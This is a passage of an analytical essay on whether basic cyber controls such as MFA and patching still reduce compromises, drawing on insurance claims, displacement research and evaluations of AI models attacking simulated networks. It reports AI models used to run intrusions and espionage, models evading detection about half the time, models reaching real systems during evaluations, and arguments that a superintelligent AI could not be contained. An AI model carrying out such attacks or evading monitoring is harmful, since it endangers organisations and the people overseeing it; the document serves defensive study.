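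This evidence therefore doesn't measure total compromise either. Constant experimentation must have taken the gangs some effort, and Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found no single reliable technique that all of them had adopted. But it found that once one group used a new technique, others copied it within weeks or months, so each gang did not have to do all the work of inventing its own.

### Remote access in ransomware claims

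Insurance claims provide a closer count of compromises. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years, each representing one company insured for a year. Among At-Bay's ransomware claims with a known entry route, attackers got in through VPN devices in 38% of cases in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. None of these claims in 2025 began with email, once a standard way to deliver ransomware.

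At-Bay also publishes the frequency of ransomware claims, indexed so that 2021 equals 100. Multiplying this index by the VPN share shows whether VPN attacks grew or other attacks shrank. This assumes that claims with an unknown route have the same mix of routes as the rest.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ransomware claims (2021 = 100) | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| VPN share | 38% | 66% | 73% |
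| Claims through VPNs | 32 | 64 | 72 |
| Claims through other routes | 51 | 33 | 27 |

Between 2023 and 2025, VPN claims rose by about 41 points and claims through other routes fell by about 25. So at most about 60% of the VPN growth could have come from attackers who moved from other routes. The remaining 40% or more was additional.

Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* attributes attackers' shift towards remote access to better email filtering. The 2024 figures fit that account, since VPN claims doubled while the others fell by a third. They would also fit if filters stopped one group of criminals while a different group independently discovered how poorly companies protected their VPNs.

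The second half of 2025 looks more like attackers finding a new opportunity. From July, the ransomware group Akira attacked companies with SonicWall devices, and ransomware claims were 53% higher than in the first half of the year. Claims from other groups' attacks stayed about level, so there is no sign that Akira's attacks replaced theirs. The year's total rose only 2% because the first half had been quiet. At-Bay had worried about VPN devices since 2023 but had not previously seen strong evidence that criminals chose victims by the make of their device.

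At-Bay scans its customers, so it could test the two explanations by following customers that have no VPN device. If gangs switched from email to VPNs because filters improved, ransomware among these customers should have fallen sharply, since email attacks no longer worked and there was no VPN to attack. If VPN attacks were added to existing attacks, the ransomware rate among these customers should have stayed about the same. The comparison would need to adjust for company size, because companies without a VPN are probably small.

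Other sources also report heavy use of remote access, but not the disappearance of email. Coalition traced 58% of its 2024 ransomware claims to perimeter devices such as VPNs and firewalls, according to IA Magazine's *Most Ransomware Incidents Start With Compromised VPN Devices*. But Coveware, which helps ransomware victims respond, still ranked phishing first in the last quarter of 2024, with remote access close behind, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. At-Bay's zero for email may partly reflect which companies it insures and what it requires of them.

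Attackers moved to VPNs, where many companies had not yet applied the same two basic controls, MFA and patching. Stolen credentials contributed to 47% of the ransomware incidents that Coalition analysed. Criminals used them against VPNs and remote desktops, where MFA would have stopped many of these attacks. Woods said in Team Cymru's interview that most of the remaining cases involved flaws that attackers exploited within weeks or a month of publication, not zero-days.

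### Why record claims do not refute the controls

At-Bay's index of all claims per policy started at 100 in 2021, fell to 96 in 2022, then rose to 121, 140 and 150 over the next three years. Controls spread over the same period, and by 2025 nearly all of Marsh McLennan's clients reported having MFA. If the controls work, one might expect claims to have fallen.

Much of the increase has little to do with break-ins. Third-party liability claims, which are mostly lawsuits, rose from 17 points of the index in 2024 to 29 in 2025. Without them, the index would have fallen from 123 to 121. About a third of these lawsuits were brought under a Californian privacy law over website tracking tools and involved no intrusion. Fraud claims were 58% above their 2021 level, and patching doesn't stop people from paying a convincing fake invoice. Ransomware claims, which patching and MFA should affect most,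 were 1% below their 2021 level.

That level figure for ransomware can support either side. The total returned to where it started even though email had dropped out as a route, as it would if attackers had moved entirely to other routes. But the total also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts doubled and controls stopped 40% of them, compromises would rise by 20% instead of 100%. Ransomware claims had fallen to 65 in 2022, the year Microsoft blocked macros, before they recovered. The macro block may not explain that drop, because At-Bay attributes the year's fall in overall claims partly to the war in Ukraine, which disrupted criminal groups there and in Russia.

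Insurance firms report opposite trends in ransomware. Business Insurance's *Cyber claims frequency falls 29% in US, Canada in 2025* (2026) reports that claims notifications from Marsh's clients in those countries fell by 29% that year and their ransomware claims by a third, which Marsh partly credited to controls such as MFA. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) reports that Cowbell saw ransomware attacks rise by 45%. Cowbell's figure is for the number of attacks, which would rise if it gained customers, even if each customer's risk stayed the same.

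Coalition's figures fall in between. Its claims rate fell by 7% in 2024, according to Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly*, then rose by 3% to 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), a net fall of about 4% over the two years. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes incident rates as stable in several countries. Changes in insurers' total claims ranged from a 29% fall to a 7% rise in the same year, so differences between their customers clearly matter more than any general trend, and none of these series can be used to measure national compromise.

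### What criminologists have found about displacement

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because street lighting, better locks and police patrols may also push crime elsewhere. Their reviews usually find that only some of the crime moves. Across 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, researchers found signs of displacement in 26% of 574 tests. In 27%, they found that crime also fell beyond the places or targets the measure covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of these evaluations had weak designs and that most did not let researchers compare the size of the displacement with the size of the gain.

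The evidence on policing is stronger. Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) reviews 65 studies, 27 of them randomised trials, in which police concentrated on the few places with the most crime. Crime fell by a small but meaningful amount in those places, and was more likely to fall than to rise in neighbouring areas.

Most of this research looks at crime moving to nearby streets over a short period. Much less of it looks at criminals switching to a different method, as the macro gangs did. Online crime also has no equivalent of nearby streets, so a study of it has to look for displaced attacks everywhere.

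*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines police action against websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. These attacks are not compromises, but sensors around the world record them, so researchers can estimate the total. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest services. Over half of the seized sites returned at new addresses, after a median of one day, but with 80% to 90% fewer visitors.

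Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most. A second wave of 13 seizures in May 2023 had little effect on attack numbers. By the formula, displacement was partial at first and nearly complete by the end of January. A before-and-after study that stopped after a month would have reported a clear success. Vu and colleagues also found signs in online discussions that users felt less safe and that some operators left the market, so repeated action may have effects that attack counts do not capture.

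### Which conditions carry over to automated attacks

When street crime is blocked in one place, only some of it moves elsewhere, largely because switching takes effort. A burglar knows a limited number of streets, and searching beyond them takes more work, with less certainty about what is there. Fewer than half of the burglars researchers interviewed said they would look for another target after something had prevented a burglary. Software that scans the whole internet removes most of this effort. The Akira campaign reached companies of every size because it searched for a particular device, which was no harder to find on another continent.

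Fear of arrest also protects neighbouring targets less online than it does on the street. A police patrol raises the offender's risk, and offenders who overestimate its reach may avoid the surrounding streets too. An automated attack that fails against a patched server takes almost no effort or money and seldom leads to an arrest, so the failure gives the attacker little reason to avoid neighbouring servers.

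The effort of developing another method does carry over, as long as people have to do the work. The work-averse attacker model centres on this effort. The exploit-kit market shrank because new flaws took too much work to find and use, whereas the macro gangs needed only another file type. How far attackers move therefore depends on how much harder the next route is, and closing a route achieves most when the alternatives are also difficult.

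Displacement also depends on whether attackers run out of victims or time first. Suppose 500 companies have the same vulnerable device and a gang has enough people to extort 50 of them a year. If 100 companies replace the device, the gang can still extort 50 of the other 400, so displacement is complete. An automated attacker that would otherwise compromise all 500 has no spare victims to turn to, so the same 100 replacements would mean 100 fewer companies compromised through the device.

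Automation could therefore reduce displacement to other victims, because the attacker was going to reach them anyway. Within each company, it would increase displacement to other routes. An attacker who can try a second and a third route with little effort has less reason to give up when the first is closed, so some of the 100 companies that replaced the device would be compromised by other means.

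## How AI attackers fare against weak and hardened networks

Attackers who used AI up to the autumn of 2026 mostly got in through familiar gaps, such as leaked passwords, missing MFA and unpatched flaws. But in tests the UK government published on 1 December, the strongest AI models broke into a simulated network that had many of the recommended defences and no planted weaknesses.

### What attackers ask AI to do

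Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes an analysis made with Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. According to Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), the analysis covers 793 attackers whom Anthropic caught misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers sorted the attackers' activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few with 40 or 50.

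To see whether AI was giving attackers anything new, the researchers counted how many known malicious programs already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the recorded uses involved a technique found in no more than one known program. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", so organisations needed to keep up with faster attacks but not to reinvent their defences.

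The median attacker used 15 techniques. Verizon's summary page wrongly prints this figure as "15%", and TechTarget wrongly describes it as the total number of techniques attackers used. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted 482 different techniques across 832 banned accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's longer account of the same research.

A well-documented technique may still be hard to stop. ATT&CK treats exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing service as one technique, whether the flaw was patched two years ago or is still unknown to the software's maker. An attacker with a zero-day would therefore count as using a common technique. The 2.5% is also a share of technique uses, not of attackers. If each of the 793 attackers used 15 techniques, 2.5% would be about 300 uses, enough for more than a third of the attackers to have tried one rare technique each.

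Most attackers used Claude to prepare attacks rather than carry them out. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 67% sought help writing malware and 65% sought help disguising malicious files or information. Only 6.5% used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. Over the year, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, and attackers increasingly used Claude for work inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise.

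AI that disguises malware weakens some baseline controls more than others. Antivirus software has to recognise a malicious program to block it, and attackers can now test disguises against it on a large scale. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes an attacker who had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products in June 2026. Application control lets only approved programs run, so a new disguise alone should not defeat it.

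Anthropic can see only its own customers, so attackers who used other companies' models or ran models on their own machines are missing from the data. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. The data end in March 2026, a month before the first big jump in the models' hacking ability.

### Intrusions in which AI did much of the work

In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices. According to GAO, the devices had weak passwords and no MFA. MFA would probably have closed this route, since Microsoft's data shows it stopped 98.6% of attacks that used leaked passwords.

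A spying campaign in 2025 was more ambitious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and stopped it. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and that Anthropic linked them with high confidence to the Chinese state. Claude did 80% to 90% of the intrusion work.

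According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign succeeded against government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers they rated medium risk. The group stood out because Claude carried out the steps and chose the next ones itself. ATT&CK has no entry for that, which is another reason a count of techniques can understate what AI has changed.

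Baseline controls would probably have closed some of the campaign's routes. The techniques Guru and colleagues list include exploiting remote services, which organisations can counter by patching and by closing services they do not need. They also include remote logins, which MFA and tighter limits on administrator accounts make harder to abuse. But these are categories of technique, so they do not show whether the exploited flaws had a patch. The group also chose its victims, so blocking one route would not necessarily have made it move to another target.

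The campaign could still provide an unusually good test of the controls, because the same attackers used the same AI against about 30 organisations. Investigators could compare patching, MFA and exposed services at the organisations Claude got into with those at the ones it did not, to see which differences mattered. The sample would be small, and some targets may have escaped only because the attackers lost interest or Anthropic stepped in.

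It is harder to tell whether closing common attack routes would have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which became public in July 2026. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was then preparing, was not involved. In other incidents that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

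If the intruder at Hugging Face got in with an exposed credential, revoking it in time would have closed the route. MFA would have helped only if the credential belonged to a person rather than a service account. If the intruder used a flaw with no patch, neither measure would have been enough. Other cases do not settle which of these happened, because a pattern that holds in most cases can have exceptions.

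By the autumn, organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. Attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

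This fits the earlier cases, but incident reports tend to miss quiet attacks through unknown flaws, whether a person or an AI agent carries them out. The NCSC's statement is good evidence that closing old weaknesses would have stopped many of these attacks, but weaker evidence that AI attackers cannot get in any other way.

### A weak network and a hardened one

Tests can show what AI attackers are able to do before criminals do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. AISI placed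 weaknesses in the network so that a complete attack route existed.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had previously beaten, in three of ten attempts.

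AISI then built Zero Energy, a range representing a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It had stronger defences and no deliberately planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. A model solved the range if it gained administrator control of the research part of the network. Models received this goal but no instructions on how to reach it.

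OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that more time or different instructions might have helped it.

The last column of the table gives a 95% interval for each model's true success rate, calculated from the number of runs.

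| Range | Model | Runs solved | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Chance could explain the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview, but it can't plausibly explain the jump from success in three in ten runs on a weak network to success in every run on a hardened one. The Astra models might still fail occasionally over more runs.

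*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The attacker at Advanced, who started with a valid password, took about five and a half hours to get from a first login to administrator rights. The AI's fastest run against a hardened network was thus no slower than a person's attack on a poorly defended company, though the starting points differ too much for a strict comparison.

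Some coverage contrasted these five hours with the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it, not AI attackers with human ones.

These model costs would hardly deter a ransomware gang. Munera cites Verizon's median ransom payment of $139,875 and reports that 69% of victims did not pay. If the other 31% each paid the median, the average across all victims would be about $43,000, some 260 times the cost of a typical solve. A real gang has other costs, and the models stopped at administrator control, without stealing or encrypting anything.

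AISI was most struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Few of the attackers that Verizon studied seem to have had such help, since nearly all of them used Claude for techniques that many malicious programs already contained.

### How hardened Zero Energy was

The table compares the defences in Zero Energy with their condition during the tests, based on Zorz's account.

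| Defence | In Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Limits on administrators | a dedicated workstation, and separate account systems for the office, management and research parts |
| Internal traffic | signed or encrypted |
| Software that blocks malicious activity | running, but only automatically |
| Patches | a set from before September 2026 |
| Credential Guard, which protects login secrets in Windows | off, because it worked badly in the simulation |
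| Separation from outside | a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems directly |
| People watching for intruders | none |

AISI intended the models to start outside, with network access but no login, and to compromise an outward-facing machine first. The router mistake let them skip that step, so Zero Energy provides little evidence about controls that keep attackers out, such as closing unneeded services. It provides more evidence about controls that should contain an attacker who is already inside.

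The network's patches were also out of date. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and Microsoft had published nearly 2,400 advisories across its products in September and October alone. Staff computers without those fixes would not have met even Level One of the Essential Eight, which allows a month to install patches. A fully patched network might have stopped some of the runs, or the models might have found other flaws.

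Attackers were known to have exploited almost none of those flaws. An organisation that rushed to fix only the exploited ones, as CISA's 2026 directive broadly allows for machines that outsiders cannot reach, would have lacked nearly all the fixes that Zero Energy lacked. It could have followed official advice on what to fix first and still looked much like Zero Energy.

AISI's solve times and costs are for the whole network, so they can't be used to work out how much any one control slowed the models. The limits on administrators are the most informative defence because poor administrator separation let the attackers at Capita spread. The models overcame a much stricter version of this control, at least without Credential Guard and with nobody watching. The control may still have delayed them by hours, which a defender who is watching can use.

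Zero Energy had no defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-monitored network, but perhaps not much easier than a badly monitored one. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes a test in which CISA's human testers attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the testers still gained broad control of both networks. Two organisations are too few to give a rate, but the test shows that having a security team does not guarantee that it will see an attack.

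Other features of Zero Energy could have made the test easier or harder than a real attack. The network was small, so the models had fewer machines to search, but it had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten systems that real companies accumulate. It also had no cloud services, and the models had no internet access. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

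AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. OpenAI reports that, in tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to talk it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. An ordinary criminal with a public account would therefore get much less help than AISI did.

Safeguards matter less once other developers release similar models openly, because users can remove the safeguards from open models. AISI found that the best open models it tested in mid-2026 trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests, and that the open models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so open models would match it between March and June 2027 if that gap held. AISI warns that the measured gap does not predict whether open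 models will repeat the jumps that closed models have made since April.

### Tests on real software

The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. In its FrontierCyber tests, a model gets a goal, such as running its own code on a particular system, but the testers do not plant a flaw for it to find. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had sorted the challenges in advance by expected difficulty.

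| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", which is consistent with its failure on every Elite challenge. But below Elite, success did not fall steadily with difficulty, as it should have if harder targets reliably resisted AI. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at each step up to Hard. By contrast, Google's login challenges failed more often against more determined attackers. People's estimates of difficulty may not match what is difficult for a model. Elite challenges seem to be beyond the models for now, but the results on easier challenges don't show how close the models are to solving them.

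A further layer of defence can help even when a flaw is unknown. GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in the part of a common browser that runs code from web pages, and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which isolates that code from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, as it normally is, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the computer. The model also broke into a widely used database program through an unknown flaw in the latest version. Patching could not have prevented that, but restricting who can connect to the database would have kept most attackers from reaching it.

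AI attackers succeeded in every completed run against a hardened network but never against fully hardened targets. These results are compatible because the two tests used the word "hardened" differently. Irregular's targets were individual products, and an Elite challenge presumably required breaking one that its maker had protected very well. Zero Energy was a network of many products that people had to configure, and one mistake in a router's settings was enough to expose its internal systems. An attacker on a network can look for the weakest machine or setting and avoid the best-protected products.

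OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest risk level, if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI's results support that rating for GPT-6 Astra on the second criterion. Irregular's results suggest that the model still fell short of the first against the best-protected systems.

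In another set of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra avoided detection 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% at both attacking simulated networks and exploiting flaws. Avoiding detection therefore improved least, although it matters most when somebody is watching the network, which Zero Energy did not test. This is encouraging for organisations that monitor their systems, but a model that escapes notice half the time still needs only a few attempts to go undetected.

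None of these results isolates the effect of a control. AISI changed the network, its defences and the models between The Last Ones and Zero Energy, and Irregular's categories contain different products. A more direct test would run one model on several copies of the same network, each lacking a different control. If AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra, it could not compare the copies by success rate, because the model already succeeds every time and removing a control could not raise that rate. The time and cost of each solve would still show a difference. A model that succeeds about half the time would be a better choice, since its success rate could rise or fall.

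### What officials advise

The NCSC responded to AISI's results the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in the leading models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. CISA's directive allows three days even for the most dangerous flaws.

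US officials had already made a similar point in September, when the FBI urged organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous, risk-based patching, according to Starks (2026) in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the danger came from vulnerabilities that people had tolerated for too long, which AI could now find and exploit on a huge scale. Neither agency has told organisations to abandon the basic controls. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws.

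Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true, because attackers may be using AI against old flaws, which adds nothing to the count of newly exploited ones. Some may also be using AI for attacks they would previously have carried out by hand, so AI-assisted attacks could rise much more than total attacks. The NCSC gave no figures that would distinguish between these possibilities.

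Its advice to expose less to the internet is based more on the real attacks than on Zero Energy, where the models did not have to get past the outer defences. AISI plans to run the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If the same model succeeds much less often from outside, that would be the first direct evidence from AISI's ranges that keeping an AI attacker out is easier than stopping it once it is in.

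## Does the benefit survive an attacker that can try every route?

Most of the attackers in the evidence so far reused a few exploits, and some gave up or went elsewhere when blocked. An attacker that can search a whole network needs only one open route. If future AI attackers search this way, closing the popular routes might do little more than change how they get in.

### One open route is enough

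Security engineers made this argument long before AI. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research describes it in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* as the traditional threat model, in which one attacker faces one defender with a list of possible attacks. If the attacker keeps going until something works, the defender must block every attack on the list, and blocking all but one is no better than blocking none. The real list also contains attacks the defender has never heard of.

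An AI could be the tireless attacker that the model assumes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligent AI, meaning one far better than humans at almost every mental task. Its online *Resources for Chapter 6* call trying to counter or contain such an AI "a dicey affair". The book's argument is not about patches, but it applies to them. A list of popular routes includes only those that human attackers have thought of and found worthwhile, and a better searcher could find others. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, similarly wrote in a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that a superintelligence's method of attack would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with".

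Defenders also struggle to find weaknesses in their own systems. The essay *AI Safety Mindset* quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone can create an algorithm that they can't break themselves, and adds that people are reluctant to search hard for problems in their own designs. A company that has closed every route its staff can think of may still know little about the routes they missed.

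Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) states the argument more exactly as an "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker needs only one path to work (the OR), but every step on that path must work (the AND). The paper concludes that attackers have a structural advantage, but that the AND helps defenders. The attacker at Advanced needed a login, then administrator rights, then a way to spread, and blocking any one of these steps would have closed that path. *Weakest Link Fallacy* gives the example of payment cards. A criminal can abuse a card number only until the issuer blacklists it, so one failure costs some money but does not bring down the whole system.

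The weakest-link argument is strongest if the attacker can try every route, needs almost no resources for each try and has no risk of getting caught. The attackers in the human evidence mostly did not meet these conditions.

### Why most insecure people escape attack

About 20% of people use a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% lose their accounts. Florêncio and Herley (2013) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that the weakest-link model cannot explain this. The gap is partly due to a shortage of attackers. Herley notes that even if the world had two million cybercriminals, its two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users can't have a personal attacker looking for their weakest point.

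Criminals therefore attack in bulk, and a bulk attack pays only if

(1 − S) × (sum of P × G over everyone attacked) > C

Here P is the chance that a particular user falls for the attack, G is what the attacker gains from that user, S is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, and C is the cost of the whole attack.

In an invented example, a criminal spends $1,000 guessing pet names as passwords for a million accounts. The guesses open 100 accounts worth $20 each, and banks stop 60% of the thefts. The criminal collects $800, loses $200 overall and abandons the method. The 100 people with weak passwords stay safe because the other 999,900 chose something harder to guess, and the criminal cannot tell in advance which accounts are theirs. Economists call this free riding. If AI cut the cost of the attack to $100, the criminal would make $700, and all 100 people would become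 victims without having changed anything.

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, explains why the same weak password can matter little in one setting and a lot in another. It distinguishes weakest-link systems, like a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point, from total-effort systems, whose strength depends on everyone's combined work. As more people are involved, total-effort systems become more reliable and weakest-link systems less so. A criminal attacking a million strangers faces something close to a total-effort defence. An attacker who has already chosen one company faces its weakest link, and each additional employee account could be that link.

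Varian also works out when an attacker gives up. The side with the lower ratio prevails when each divides the cost of another unit of effort by what it stands to gain. Suppose that an hour of defence cancels out an hour of attack. A company pays $100 an hour to protect something worth $1 million to it, a ratio of 0.0001. The attacker pays $200 an hour for a prize worth $100,000, a ratio of 0.002, so it gives up, and the company needs only enough defence to deter it. If AI lowers the attacker's cost to $5 an hour, its ratio falls to 0.00005, so it keeps attacking and the company has to defend itself as hard as it can. In this model, cheap attacks are dangerous only if defence does not become cheaper too. If AI also lowers the company's cost to $10 an hour, the company's ratio falls to 0.00001 and the attacker gives up again.

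The evidence from human attackers therefore depends on attackers who have to spend effort, choose among many victims and stop when an attack isn't worthwhile. Herley says that if attacks cost nothing or the prize is infinite, the traditional model applies and the defender can't neglect anything. He argues that costs are never zero, because otherwise spam would overwhelm all other traffic. AI attackers still have to pay for computing, but the median cost of $168 for taking over the Zero Energy test network is small compared with what a company would lose.

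Difficulty turning access into money also limits attackers. Herley reports that thieves can steal bank passwords in bulk but struggle to recruit enough money mules, the people who pass stolen funds on before the bank reverses the transfer. Ransomware has since made it much easier to sell access back to its owner. A spy who wants documents, or an AI trying to take control of computers, doesn't need to make money from access. Florêncio and Herley study consumers rather than companies, and they exclude state-backed groups and anyone pursuing a particular victim. Their explanation of why most people escape attack was therefore not meant to cover the most worrying AI attackers.

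### Twenty routes into one network

An invented network shows how much closing the popular routes is worth against different attackers. It has 20 routes. Three are cheap to try and each works 30% of the time. The other 17 are hard and each works 5% of the time. The routes are independent, so a failure on one reveals nothing about the others. An attacker who tries only the cheap routes gets in unless all three fail:

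1 − 0.7³ = 66%

Closing the three routes completely stops an attacker who tries only those routes. An attacker who tries all 20 gets in 86% of the time when the three are open (1 − 0.7³ × 0.95¹⁷) and still gets in 58% of the time when they are closed (1 − 0.95¹⁷).

| Attacker | Cheap routes open | Cheap routes closed |
|---|---|---|
| Tries only the cheap routes | 66% | 0% |
| Tries all routes, hard ones work 5% of the time | 86% | 58% |
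| Tries all routes, hard ones work 20% of the time | 99% | 98% |
| Hard ones work 5% of the time, 10% chance of being caught after each failure | 69% | 32% |
| Hard ones work 20% of the time, 10% chance of being caught after each failure | 79% | 71% |

Unless the attacker risks being caught, the benefit of closing some routes is

benefit = chance that every other route holds × chance that a closed route would have worked

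In the second row, the gain is 0.418 × 0.657, or about 27 percentage points. If the hard routes work 20% of the time, the chance that all 17 hold drops to 2%, and closing the easy ones gains less than two points. The weakest-link argument is then almost exactly right. An AI attacker could cause this by improving only at the hard routes. An AI attacker succeeded in every completed run against Zero Energy, which suggests that some networks are already in this position when nobody is watching them.

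At a 5% success rate, the thorough attacker reduces the relative benefit from 100% to about a third, but the number of compromises prevented can still rise. Suppose human criminals reach only 5% of companies in a year and try only the routes that take little effort. Closing those routes then prevents about three compromises per 100 companies. If an AI attacker reaches every company and tries all 20 routes, closing the same ones prevents about 27. Many organisations with open routes have escaped so far because nobody attacked them, so a control that seemed to make little difference may start to matter when attackers reach everyone.

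The last two rows of the table add a defender who notices things. After each failed try, there is a 10% chance that somebody catches the attacker and ends the attack. On a hard route, the chance of failing and being able to continue is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, so with the cheap routes closed the chance of getting in is

0.05 × (1 − 0.855¹⁷) / (1 − 0.855) = 32%

Closing the easy routes helps more when there is detection, because an attacker left with only hard routes fails more often and each failure is a chance to be caught. Closing them cuts the thorough attacker's success by a third without detection and by more than half with it.

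The example's least realistic assumption is that each route's chance of working is independent of the others. A company with badly configured servers probably has several weak routes, while a careful one may have none. Suppose the hard routes each work 10% of the time at half of companies and never at the other half, which keeps the average at 5%. After companies close the easy routes, the thorough attacker gets into 42% of them, compared with 58% if the routes were independent. The figure is lower because clustered weaknesses leave more companies with no other way in.

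The success rate of each route depends partly on how many layers of defence protect it. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models AI attackers whose attempts differ from one another, unlike those of a computer worm, which tries the same thing everywhere. An attempt succeeds only if it gets through all n layers, each of which fails with probability p. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

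L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

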